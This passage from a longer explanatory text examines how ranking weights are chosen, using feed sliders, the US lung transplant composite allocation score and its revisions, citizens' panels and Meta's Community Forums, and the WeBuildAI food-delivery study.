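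Individual sliders can't solve that problem even if nearly everyone dislikes the result. A user might enjoy a few furious posts at lunch and still prefer a network where careful writing gets the most readers. By turning outrage down, this user would lose the furious posts and have almost no effect on what people write. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the slider alone, even though the group ends up worse off when everyone does. In a vote on a common default, the same user would be choosing for other people's feeds as well as their own.

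Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each person can adjust their feed, with the limits set by voting or some other democratic method. A platform might let users change how much of a value appears in their feed only within a certain range of what other users see. If the range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the user at the 90th percentile saw 10 hostile posts in every 50, nobody could ask for more than 10. But if most people turned hostility up, the ceiling would rise too, just when it was most needed. A fixed ceiling would avoid this, but somebody would have to justify the number.

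The researchers mainly want to stop people from muting opposing values completely, which seems harder to justify than a limit on hostility. Someone who has been the target of racist abuse has an excellent reason to want none of it in their feed, and it is hard to see how the public benefits from making that person see a little.

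## How the United States set the weights for donor lungs

Patients who need a lung transplant must share one ranking, unlike people who adjust the sliders on their own feeds, because a lung that goes to one patient is lost to the rest. Somebody has to set the weights for that shared ranking. In the United States a public committee did this over about three years, and its records include minutes, simulation results and tallies of its members' votes.

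The committee belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for allocating donated organs. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees OPTN. Since 9 March 2023, OPTN's ranking system has scored the candidates for each donor, and the lungs go to the highest scorer whose transplant team accepts the offer.

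### The composite allocation score

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained to OPTN's board that the score is a weighted sum of nine ratings, each from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25 percent, so a patient rated 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points for it. New weights took effect in May 2026, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives both the original and new weights. This table combines the two original ratings for distance.

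| Part of the score | What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Many expected days of life in the five years after it | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Few donors with a suitable blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Few donors whose tissue the patient's immune system would tolerate | 5 | 4.72 |
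| Height | Few donors of a suitable size | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Living donor | Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Ease of placement | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

Most of these aims come from federal rules, which require OPTN to avoid futile transplants, promote patients' access and place organs efficiently. The rules also forbid ranking people by where they live or are listed, except to the extent that the other requirements make it necessary. OPTN's committee therefore had less freedom to choose what to count than a company's engineers have, but the rules did not specify the weights.

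The committee also had to choose a curve for each rating. It made the urgency curve steep for patients with little time left. Miller and Alcorn explain that someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance each day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1 percent. The committee used a straight line for survival after transplant because it saw each extra day of life as equally useful.

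In this invented example, Ana is very ill and far from the donor. Ben is less ill, is close to the donor, and is likely to live longer after a transplant. Both are adults with blood type O and get no points for antibodies, height or past donation.

| Part of the score | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, 2023 | Ben, 2023 | Ana, 2026 | Ben, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 64 | 20 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 4.7 |
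| Survival after transplant | 60 | 80 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Ease of placement | 50 | 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Total | | | 41.0 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 43.3 |

Ana gets the offer under the 2023 weights and Ben gets it under the 2026 weights, although neither patient has changed. The example keeps the distance ratings fixed, but a new distance curve took effect along with the 2026 weights. Moving five points out of 100 raised the weight on placement from 0.40 to 0.64 times the weight on urgency, a 59 percent increase in the exchange rate.

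### What the old rules implied about distance

Until November 2017, local patients got the first offers. ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change* reports that, after a lawsuit that year, the first offers went to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. The rules sorted patients into 36 ordered classes by distance, age and blood type. Within most classes, they ranked people by the lung allocation score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100 and counted urgency twice as heavily as survival after transplant. No patient could overtake anyone in a higher class, so someone close to death 251 nautical miles away ranked below a much healthier patient at 249.

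These rules contained no weight for distance, so nobody could look one up. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated one from 6,466 rankings made for adult donors in 2018. They treated each ranking as a set of choices and looked for the weights that came closest to reproducing the order. Their formula for adult donors was roughly

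score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles + blood type − 1.601 if the patient is under 12

where blood type adds 1.008 if it is identical to the donor's and subtracts 1.008 if it is not. Dividing 0.040 by 0.007 gives the exchange rate, 5.7 miles for one LAS point. A patient with an LAS of 45 would rank ahead of one with 70 who was 150 miles further away.

Stewart and colleagues compared the factors by calculating how much each could change the score across its whole range. Distance, which ran up to 4,415 miles, could change the score by 30.9 points, the LAS by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore accounts for 30.9 of 38.4 points, or 81 percent, which is the figure the committee used.

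The 81 percent depends on the longest distance in the data. If the analysts had counted distances only up to 1,000 miles, the same formula would have given distance 48 percent. The exchange rate doesn't depend on the longest distance, but it averages two extremes, because under the old rules distance was ignored within a circle and decisive across its edge. The formula still put about nine in ten pairs of patients in the same order as the real rules, so it describes those rules well. Stewart and colleagues caution that the weights may not be what the people who wrote the rules intended. The weights were most useful for letting committee members compare what they had inherited with what they wanted.

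### Turning comparisons into weights

To find out what people wanted, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare aims two at a time. For each pair, a participant says which aim matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The lung exercise had six aims, which make 15 pairs.

Suppose a participant compares only three aims. She says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant and 9 times as much as ease of placement, and that survival matters 3 times as much as ease of placement. Each row of this table shows how many times as much one aim matters as each of the others.

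| | Urgency | Survival | Placement | Typical value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.62 | 0.64 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| Placement | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The typical value is the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the row's three numbers. Dividing each typical value by their total of 4.10 gives the weights. Her answers don't quite agree, since 2 times 3 is 6 but she put the ratio of urgency to placement at 9. The calculation gives a ratio of about 7.9. If she had said 6, the weights would have been exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

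The method is easy to use and can detect inconsistent answers, but its scale can distort strong views. A participant who thinks urgency matters 5 times as much as survival, and survival 5 times as much as placement, should say that urgency matters 25 times as much as placement. But the scale stops at 9, and an answer of 9 gives placement a weight of 5.8 percent instead of 3.2 percent.

A more serious problem, which the UK government's handbook on weighting warns about, is that people compare the names of the values without considering how large a difference each name stands for. "Urgency" could mean the difference between one day and a year to live, or between 300 days and 310. "Placement" could mean 50 miles or 3,000.

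### Who took part

OPTN opened the exercise to anyone in August 2020, and 196 people had completed it by the time it closed on 1 October. According to the OPTN (2020) minutes of 15 October, 44 percent of them were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. Another 9 percent worked for organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals. Only 5 percent described themselves as general public or other.

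Of the 57 people in the patient group, 67 percent had received a transplant or were related to a recipient. Only 17 percent, about ten people, were waiting for one or were related to someone who was. The group included many patients from around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

Most groups ranked children and survival after transplant near the top and ease of placement near the bottom. Procurement staff gave placement more weight than other groups did, and ranked past living donors first. Committee members, who did the exercise separately, gave 75% of the weight for survival to urgency (survival on the waiting list) and 25% to survival after transplant. In the public results, the split was about equal.

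When a member asked whether fewer than 200 people could represent the community, staff answered that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that informed participation mattered more than numbers. That is a fair answer if the purpose is to find out what reasons people have, but a weaker one when the percentages themselves are used as reasons. Miller and Alcorn later justify several weights by saying what "the community" preferred.

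Their figures are also inconsistent. They report that the exercise gave about a quarter of the weight to each kind of survival, 20 percent to children, 12 percent to living donors and 10 percent to placement, which adds up to about 92 percent. Elsewhere they put biological disadvantage at about 40 percent. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or describe something narrower.

### From percentages to miles

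On 21 October 2020 the committee looked at what the answers would mean for actual patients. The OPTN (2020) minutes of that meeting give the exchange rates in nautical miles:

| What is worth this many miles | Old rules | Committee's answers | Public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One more day of life after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
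| One LAS point | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |

These rates apply only to distances long enough to need a flight, because the distance curves are steeper close to the donor. One member called the numbers unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included figures. That member knew the subject far better than most participants, and their comment is direct evidence of the problem with comparing names without figures. Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios instead, but thought that format worked less well with patients. Even the simpler questions were hard on some patients, who felt they were playing God.

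Members then debated each pair and took an informal poll on it. Urgency beat ease of placement by 14 votes to 1, with 1 for equal weight. Priority for children beat urgency by 13 to 1, with 1 for equal weight. One member couldn't see how to justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who had the same disease and was close to death. Others relied on the "fair innings" argument, which holds that people who have had few years of life have a claim to more.

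Members were less settled on how to weigh urgency against survival after transplant: 9 voted for urgency, 3 for survival and 2 for equal weight. Several said they had judged survival over one year and would have answered differently over a longer period. Almost all recipients live for a year, so a one-year measure barely distinguishes between patients. The committee therefore learned that it had framed the question badly, which a larger sample would not have revealed. It scheduled another round of the exercise for two days later, and afterwards extended the measure to five years.

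Ten of the 15 members who voted wanted to drop the extra points for past living donors. Donating a kidney doesn't cause lung disease, and past donors very rarely need a lung transplant. The result of the public exercise was a weight of 12 percent, and OPTN's ethics committee supported priority for past donors whatever organ they needed. The lung committee chose 5 percent, a number that came from neither the exercise nor the poll, and gave its reasons.

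### Simulations, curves and the vote

OPTN put a tool online that let anyone change the weights and curves and see how sample patients moved up or down the list. Staff asked members to try their own answers in it. People who sought out the tool could see much of what the pairwise questions had left out, but others could not.

The committee then commissioned simulations from the national transplant registry. In the second round, six sets of weights competed with the old rules. Five of the seven results show the main trade-offs:

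| Weights | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs likely to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 | 81.3% |
| Equal survival weights, placement 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 | 79.0% |
| Equal survival weights, placement 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 | 73.1% |
| Equal survival weights, placement 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 | 69.4% |
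| Urgency counted double, placement 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 | 78.2% |

Every version of the new weights cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third. Under the old rules, lungs had traveled furthest for the least urgent patients. The new weights would send lungs long distances mainly for patients in great need.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning on simulation data to draw trade-off curves. The curves showed that as the weight on distance fell, further cuts saved fewer lives and added more miles. Children's transplant rates hardly improved once the weight given to children passed 20 percent, so the committee set it at 20 percent. The curves also suggested that a weight above 10 percent on blood type would overcompensate, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than the rest.

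The choice between equal survival weights and double weight on urgency was harder. Doubling urgency meant 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list but slightly more deaths after transplant. Miller and Alcorn say that equal weights gave the best combined survival, and they support this with a separate chart. It isn't obvious from the two averages in the table, because their difference of 0.27 percentage points amounts to 29 deaths only among more than 10,000 recipients. For comparison, about 3,800 people joined the lung waiting list in 2024, a record according to the registry, SRTR.

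Predictions of survival after transplant are also poor. The five-year model correctly picked which of two patients would live longer 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some public commenters argued that such a weak prediction deserved less weight. Milli and colleagues' analysis of feeds also supports giving noisier predictions less weight. The committee answered the ethical question better than the statistical one. It replied that the measure was still valuable, that the one-year model was hardly better (60.6 percent), and that making good use of scarce organs justified equal weights.

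The public comment period ran from 3 August to 30 September 2021 and drew 237 comments. Fewer than 1 percent of respondents opposed the proposal. Some commenters thought ease of placement might need a weight above 10 percent, because the score didn't capture every logistical difficulty. The committee kept its weights and promised to monitor the results. The proposal went to the board on 6 December 2021.

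### A curve that cost blood type O patients transplants

The first serious fault in the new system was in the rating curve for blood type. Under the original curve, a patient got many points only if very few donors had a suitable blood type. Type O patients can accept lungs from about half of donors, so they got less than half of the five points available. No other blood type has fewer suitable donors, so no patient could earn the rest. The curve also ignored the fact that type O patients, who can use only type O lungs, compete for them with patients of every other type.

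Medical Xpress (2024) reports that OPTN acknowledged the error in July 2023 and estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months. A University of Colorado team put the likely loss at 138 transplants. Nearly half of Americans have type O blood. The simulations had not revealed the problem, and had suggested that a weight of about 5 percent would make access most equal.

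OPTN corrected the curve that converts blood type into points but did not change the weight given to blood type. From 27 September 2023, type O candidates received 5 points, type B 2.2382, type A 0.3032 and type AB none, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network under contract. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* reports that transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6 percent in the first three months. The median distance lungs travelled also rose, to 417 nautical miles, compared with 353 in the simulation.

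### What happened to patients

OPTN (2024) compared the first year of the new score with the year before. The transplant rate rose by 16 percent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. The rate at which people died on the list or left it because they had become too ill fell by 29 percent, from 24 to 17. The simulations had correctly predicted that this second rate would fall, but they had also predicted a lower transplant rate.

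A comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the new weights from that of other changes, such as a larger supply of usable lungs. But the gains were greatest where the weights should have had the most effect. In a study presented in 2025 and covered by RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, the most urgent 5 percent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting for a transplant than under the rules before 2017. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early national and multicentre studies, also found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

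Women still receive lung transplants at a lower rate than comparable men, though the gap narrowed after the change. Their rate was about 68 percent of the men's in the year before and 84 percent in the year after, according to HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men*. Points for height may have helped, since women are shorter on average.

MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation increase transplant rates* (2024) reports that researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found significant inequity by blood type and height. They propose scoring a patient's combination of traits instead of adding separate points for each. If half of donors suit a patient's blood type and a fifth suit their height, only about a tenth suit both, assuming the two traits are unrelated. When points rise steeply as compatible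 donors become rarer, the score for a one-in-ten match can be much higher than the two separate awards added together. Changing the three biology weights would not remove this problem, because it comes from using a weighted sum.

### The board's emergency change

In October 2025 the committee was again looking for ways to improve access for type O patients. That month HRSA reported that more organs were going to patients out of sequence, which means staff offered them to someone other than the next person on the list. The rise coincided with the new score. When many distant hospitals appear near the top of a list, procurement staff must contact more of them while the lungs deteriorate, and may skip ahead to a hospital they expect to accept.

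On 30 October, the committee reviewed its first simulations of a higher weight on placement, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes. On 20 November, the board voted to raise that weight from 10 to 15 percent and reduce the other weights in proportion. It also adopted a single new curve for distance. OPTN expected shorter journeys and simpler logistics, but said the change would not end out-of-sequence offers completely.

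The committee's recorded position on the change was mixed. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of the board meeting, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system then, partly because out-of-sequence offers were already falling. But it also voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that this combination was the most responsible option if the board had to act at once. In the committee's simulations, the combination avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, though short patients remained vulnerable. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against the change, however, says the committee's experts unanimously opposed it.

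The new weights took effect in May 2026 under an emergency procedure, followed by a public comment period that closed on 3 July. Seventeen patient organizations had already signed a protest letter. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that OPTN had not shown enough evidence of the problem or of the remedy's effectiveness.

A good argument for the higher weight is that if staff bypass the list, its weights no longer decide who gets the lungs, and patients can't check the choices staff make instead. The 2021 simulations also suggest that the higher weight would increase waiting-list deaths only modestly, from 260 at 10 percent to 269 at 15 percent. This estimate is rough because the simulations used the old distance curves and took the extra weight only from the two kinds of survival.

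The procedure is much harder to defend. The dates in OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) show that OPTN held a two-week comment period before the 2023 blood type correction and still had the new points in use five weeks after comments opened. More than five months passed between the board's vote in 2025 and the start of the new weights, so OPTN had time to ask patients first.

### How well the process worked

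OPTN did much more to justify its weights than the companies that rank feeds. Anyone can read why children get 20 points and try other numbers. Critics used the published rules and data to show that the blood type curve harmed patients, and OPTN changed it within months. A transplant team that thinks a patient's score is wrong can ask a review board for an exception. Patients need reasons and a way to object even more than app users do, because they can't switch to a rival list.

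The choice of participants is the weakest part of the process. Valapour describes the adjustable weights as a way to reflect the "collective ethos of the lung transplant community", which is a narrower group than the public that donates the organs and pays for much of the care. Professionals were most of the participants in the exercise and dominated the committee's discussions. People whose doctors never referred them for a transplant had little chance of hearing about the exercise or the discussions. A panel chosen by lot could have included some of them, and a formal voting rule would have shown how different groups' answers were combined into one result.

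The committee still needed professional knowledge, and averaging hid some of it. Procurement staff, who would have to carry out the ranking, were only 9 percent of participants, so their greater concern for placement hardly affected the overall result. Their answers may have reflected both a preference and a prediction that a list with so little weight on distance would be hard to follow. Pairwise weighting can't separate the two, but the committee could have done so by asking procurement staff how many hospitals they could contact before a lung became unusable, and then testing that limit in the simulations.

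### What carries over to kidneys

In December 2018, OPTN's board chose this kind of score as the framework for all organs, including kidneys. Lungs were the first to switch, partly because their old score already contained formulas for estimating survival with and without a transplant.

The method used to set the lung weights is easier to apply to other organs than the weights themselves. Kidneys last longer outside the body than lungs and often travel on commercial flights, so each mile should lower a candidate's score by less, and the curve that converts distance into points should change slope at different distances. Kidney rules already gave priority to past living donors and to patients with antibodies against almost all donors. For the second group, the rules used hard cut-offs at 98 and 99 percent of donors, which a continuous curve could replace. The case for giving living donors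 priority is also much stronger for kidneys, because someone who donates a kidney may later need one as a result. Staff told the lung committee in 2020 that its decision on living donors would set a precedent for other organs but would not necessarily apply to them.

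## Citizens' panels on platform rules

Most members of the committee that set the weights for donor lungs were professionals, and the public exercise drew people who had heard about it. For a citizens' panel, organizers instead choose ordinary people by lottery and then teach them about the question. Dozens of countries have held more than 1,500 such assemblies over 20 years (The Tyee, 2026), and Meta has used a similar method to consult the public. As of December 2026, no citizens' panel appears to have set the weights of a working feed.

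### From a lottery to a verdict

Organizers usually invite many people, then draw members by lot from those who volunteer, within quotas for traits such as age, region and education. The quotas matter because a simple lottery for 42 seats would entirely leave out a group that makes up 5 percent of the population about 12 percent of the time. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that at least 40 assemblies have used one algorithm designed to make the selection fair.

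Members then study briefings that present several sides, talk in small groups and question experts. In a citizens' assembly, they finish by voting on recommendations. Canada's assembly on harmful online speech had 42 members, who spent more than 40 hours on the subject and agreed on 43 recommendations. They concluded that social media companies owe their users a duty of care.

A Deliberative Poll, a format James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in 1988, often takes only a weekend, and its members do not have to reach agreement. They answer the same questions before and after the discussions, and their final answers are the result.

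### Meta's Community Forums

Meta lists six forums since 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has been its main partner.

| Date | Subject | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Misleading climate posts | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
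| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, across the industry | India, US | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, US | 550 |

Participants in the virtual reality forum rated 56 proposals. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that support for making spaces with repeated bullying less visible rose from 53 to 63 percent, but only 43 percent wanted to remove those spaces. The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly also rose by about ten percentage points after deliberation.

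Participants in the 2023 forum were "representative" only in a loose sense. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels that anyone could join. A third of them were interested in taking part, and about 9 percent of those interviewed did. The analysts weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but weighting cannot fully correct for any greater interest in political discussion among those who took part.

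Another 1,108 people, in control groups, answered both surveys without deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes. For example, American participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support in the control group fell about two-fifths as much, a difference of 0.60 points.

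*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's announcement, highlighted shifts in participants' views of up to 20.5 percent. Compared with the control groups, participants changed their views significantly on 11 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. With roughly 36 proposals tested in each country, chance alone would produce about two such results. The evidence that deliberation changed minds is fairly good for Spain and weak for the United States. The control groups also came from people who had wanted to take part, so they can't show whether participants think like people who weren't interested.

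The forum on AI glasses asked participants who should make the rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that by the end, 67.9 percent of the 319 American participants wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, up from 59.2 percent at the start. But the share without an opinion fell by 9 points, and the average rating did not change significantly. Only 23.9 percent wanted companies to decide.

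### What Meta did with the answers

Meta credits the virtual reality forum with a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", which it describes as a tool that can automatically mute other people's swearing. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the chatbot forum influenced its notices to users, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default for AI agents.

These effects are plausible, but Meta does not show what it would have done without the forums. None of its examples is a plan it dropped because participants opposed it. Muting tools and notices are easier for a company to accept than a ranking change that reduces engagement. After criticism, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and to support independent research on the data. The lab also arranged calls to tell past participants what had happened, according to *Meta and Stanford’s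 Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

### A vote on downranking

The 2022 climate pilot came closest to a decision about feed ranking. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy hired by Meta, ran three online assemblies on posts that mislead people about climate change without making a claim that fact-checkers could show to be false. Members could vote to inform users, reduce the posts' spread (for instance by ranking them lower), ban the posts or do nothing.

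All three assemblies preferred informing users. Members generally opposed downranking because they thought it would reduce discussion, so a panel won't necessarily want stricter ranking. However, the organizers gave members no evidence on how well each option worked, and some members had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones.

Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reports that Meta supplied the options and at first refused to tell a journalist what the groups had decided. The published verdict was also unclear. BIT first wrote that the assemblies wanted action "to curb the spread" of such posts, but later wrote that members generally opposed limits on sharing them. Neither account gives vote counts.

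### Ovadya's platform assemblies

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, proposed giving panels more power in 2021. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* sets out this plan, using Facebook's rules on political advertising in the United States as an example:

1. Facebook pays a fixed sum to an independent organization and names the question.
2. It commits in advance to adopt any proposal that wins more than, say, 70 percent of the vote, or to explain why it rejects any that wins more than 50 percent. It could also promise both.
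3. The organization invites politicians, experts, campaigners and company staff to argue their case.
4. All users in the country, and possibly non-users, can enter a lottery for about 100 paid places.
5. Members spend one to three weekends learning and at least one more deliberating. They can call further experts and write their own proposals before voting.
6. Facebook does what it promised.

A citizens' assembly on platform rules could take less than three months from start to finish. One of the questions Ovadya lists for such assemblies is what recommendation systems should reward. Ovadya has also presented the assemblies alongside "bridging-based ranking", which favours posts that bridge divides.

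With only 100 members, a panel could exceed the 70 percent threshold by chance. If 65 percent of the whole population would support a proposal after the same briefing, a randomly drawn panel would have about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding 70 percent. A company could reduce that risk by using a larger panel or repeating close votes.

### From "less visible" to a number

Suppose a panel tells a platform to make a certain kind of post less visible. The ranker has 1,000 candidate posts with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the user will look at the top 50. One such post scores 0.98, so it ranks about 20th.

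| Score multiplied by | New score | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.960 | 40th |
| 0.95 | 0.931 | 69th |
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 510th |

All three multipliers make the post less visible, but the user still sees it with the first and never reaches it with the other two. The panel's wording doesn't specify whether the cut should be 2 percent or 5 percent, so an engineer would decide.

When 63 percent of people want a penalty, that figure doesn't show how large the penalty should be. Average ratings have a similar problem, because participants who rate proposals one at a time can support aims that conflict. In Brazil, 83.2 percent ended up supporting chatbots that use people's online activity with permission, and 61.2 percent supported prioritizing standard answers that don't use personal data, so at least 44 percent supported both. A company could reconcile the two with a standard default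 and an opt-in, but the ratings don't show how much personalization people would give up for more privacy.

*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes asking a representative sample of citizens to score news stories for their public value, and using the scores to reorder feeds. This would let the public decide what counts as valuable, a decision MySky's developers make themselves for their "constructive" slider. Someone would still have to choose how much weight to give the public's scores relative to predicted clicks.

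### Three possible mandates

A platform could instead ask a panel for an answer that engineers can use. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mandate | A possible verdict | What members need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the weights | "A reply counts as much as four likes" | The scale and spread of every score |
| Choose among simulated rankings | "We prefer feed C" | What each feed looks like and its effects across all users |
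| Set limits | "At most 1 view in 1,000 may go to false health claims" | The current level, the cost of lowering it and how the company measures it |

Choosing weights directly leaves engineers the least room for interpretation, but it requires the most technical knowledge. Even on the lung committee, a member found the results unsettling after staff translated the answers into miles. The weights would also become outdated quickly as engineers retrained the models.

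Simulated rankings let members judge feeds they can read. Staff could also infer weights from a series of paired choices. But a short sample will usually miss rare harms. If one post in 500 is dangerous, a sample of 20 posts has only a 4 percent chance of containing one, so members would need totals as well as examples. The simulation may also mispredict how publishers will respond. And the company can largely determine the panel's choice by offering one attractive feed and four terrible ones.

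When a panel sets limits, its members decide what they will tolerate and engineers choose the weights. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 views now go to false health claims, and simulations suggest that cutting this to 2 would reduce time on the app by 0.5 percent, while cutting it to 1 would reduce time by 3 percent. Members don't need to understand the ranker to decide whether going from 2 to 1 is worthwhile, but they need to trust the forecast and agree on what counts as false.

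A panel that meets for a few weekends would probably do best to set limits after seeing simulated results for several possible limits. It should also have a say in what the ranker maximizes within those limits.

### Why accept a panel's decision?

The case for panels has four premises:

1. A panel drawn by lot resembles the people the ranking affects.
2. Its members learn enough to make an informed judgement.
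3. They have no financial interest in the company's success.
4. People have more reason to accept a decision from such a group than from company staff.

If all four hold, a panel's weights or limits are more legitimate than those set by the company alone.

A panel is likely to resemble the public more closely than a company's ranking team does. The resemblance is imperfect, as the 2023 recruitment figures show, and a panel of users excludes non-users whom the feed affects. Organizers can reduce these gaps. Meta's forums offer internet access and childcare, and Ovadya wants to include non-users where possible.

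The evidence that members learn is encouraging, but a ten-point gain on a short quiz doesn't show that they understand a trade-off. The climate pilot's members discussed downranking without knowing whether it worked. Better briefings could fix that, but only if the company releases its experimental results.

The strongest argument for citizens' panels is that their members are financially independent of the platform, so none of them loses a bonus if people spend less time on the app. But members have other interests, and may care more about a free and entertaining service than about outsiders.

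The fourth premise is contestable. People who weren't on the panel didn't choose its members and haven't heard the evidence that persuaded them, so they may reasonably ask why 100 strangers should decide. Broadcasting the expert hearings, as Ovadya proposes, and publishing the reasons on both sides would help, because outsiders could then judge the arguments themselves instead of deferring to a panel chosen by lottery.

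### Who sets the question, and who has to listen?

A panel's sponsor can shape the result before discussion begins. Harris (2022) wrote in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* that Meta chose to focus on closed virtual spaces. Meta also picked the four countries for 2023. None of the main questions Meta lists for its forums is about how much engagement a feed should give up for another value. An independent body could choose the questions instead, and Ovadya suggests that something like Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, might do so. Governments can also convene panels, as the European Commission did with one on democratic resilience that finished in November 2026. In the United States, though, a government that imposed a panel's weights on a feed would face an obstacle in the platform's free speech rights.

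A company can also ignore a panel's advice. Harris called the forum's recommendations "non-binding", yet 79 percent of participants in the virtual reality forum were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Ovadya's advance commitment addresses this problem better than a promise to listen, because outsiders can see whether the company kept its word. A contract or law would make the commitment stronger, since a chief executive can withdraw a voluntary promise when a verdict is expensive.

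A panel from one country can't represent all the users of a global service. After the 2023 deliberations, 65 percent of Brazilians but only 32 percent of Germans supported letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalize their answers. Each country could set its own limits. This is technically possible, since Facebook was already adjusting its feed's objectives by country in 2018. But posts cross borders, so some limits would need an international panel. The 32-country forum, which worked in 23 languages, suggests that such a panel is feasible, but a single worldwide average could hide disagreements like the one between Brazil and Germany.

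Ranking weights also change faster than panels can meet, as X's frequent adjustments show. Meta has responded by asking about principles, which last longer, but a principle such as transparency leaves almost every difficult choice to staff. Limits on results are more specific and can stay in place when the model changes. A panel can also be permanent, like the Paris assembly that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy discusses in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A standing panel with rotating members could meet twice a year to check whether the feed had stayed within its limits and to revise them, while engineers kept adjusting the weights between meetings.

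## Voting on food deliveries and on the weights themselves

A panel that meets a few times a year can't vote on each of the thousands of decisions a ranker may make in a day. One alternative is to build a model of each person's judgement and have the models vote on every decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

Shops, caterers and other donors call the charity when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher picks a food pantry, shelter or other nonprofit to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers had often chosen whoever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more evenly and reach needier places. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives. The staff were unsure how to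 balance fairness against driving distance.

### A model of each participant

Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants from four groups: staff, donors, recipient organizations and volunteers. The charity invited people by email, and the researchers took those who replied first while trying to keep the group varied. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. Employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead.

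Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of invented recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty, income and access to fresh food, and in how recently and how often they had received donations. Software then modeled each participant's choices as a weighted sum, like the formula behind a feed, using the weights that best explained the answers. If someone keeps choosing a pantry half an hour away that has waited 12 weeks over one ten minutes away that got food last week, the model puts more weight on waiting than on distance.

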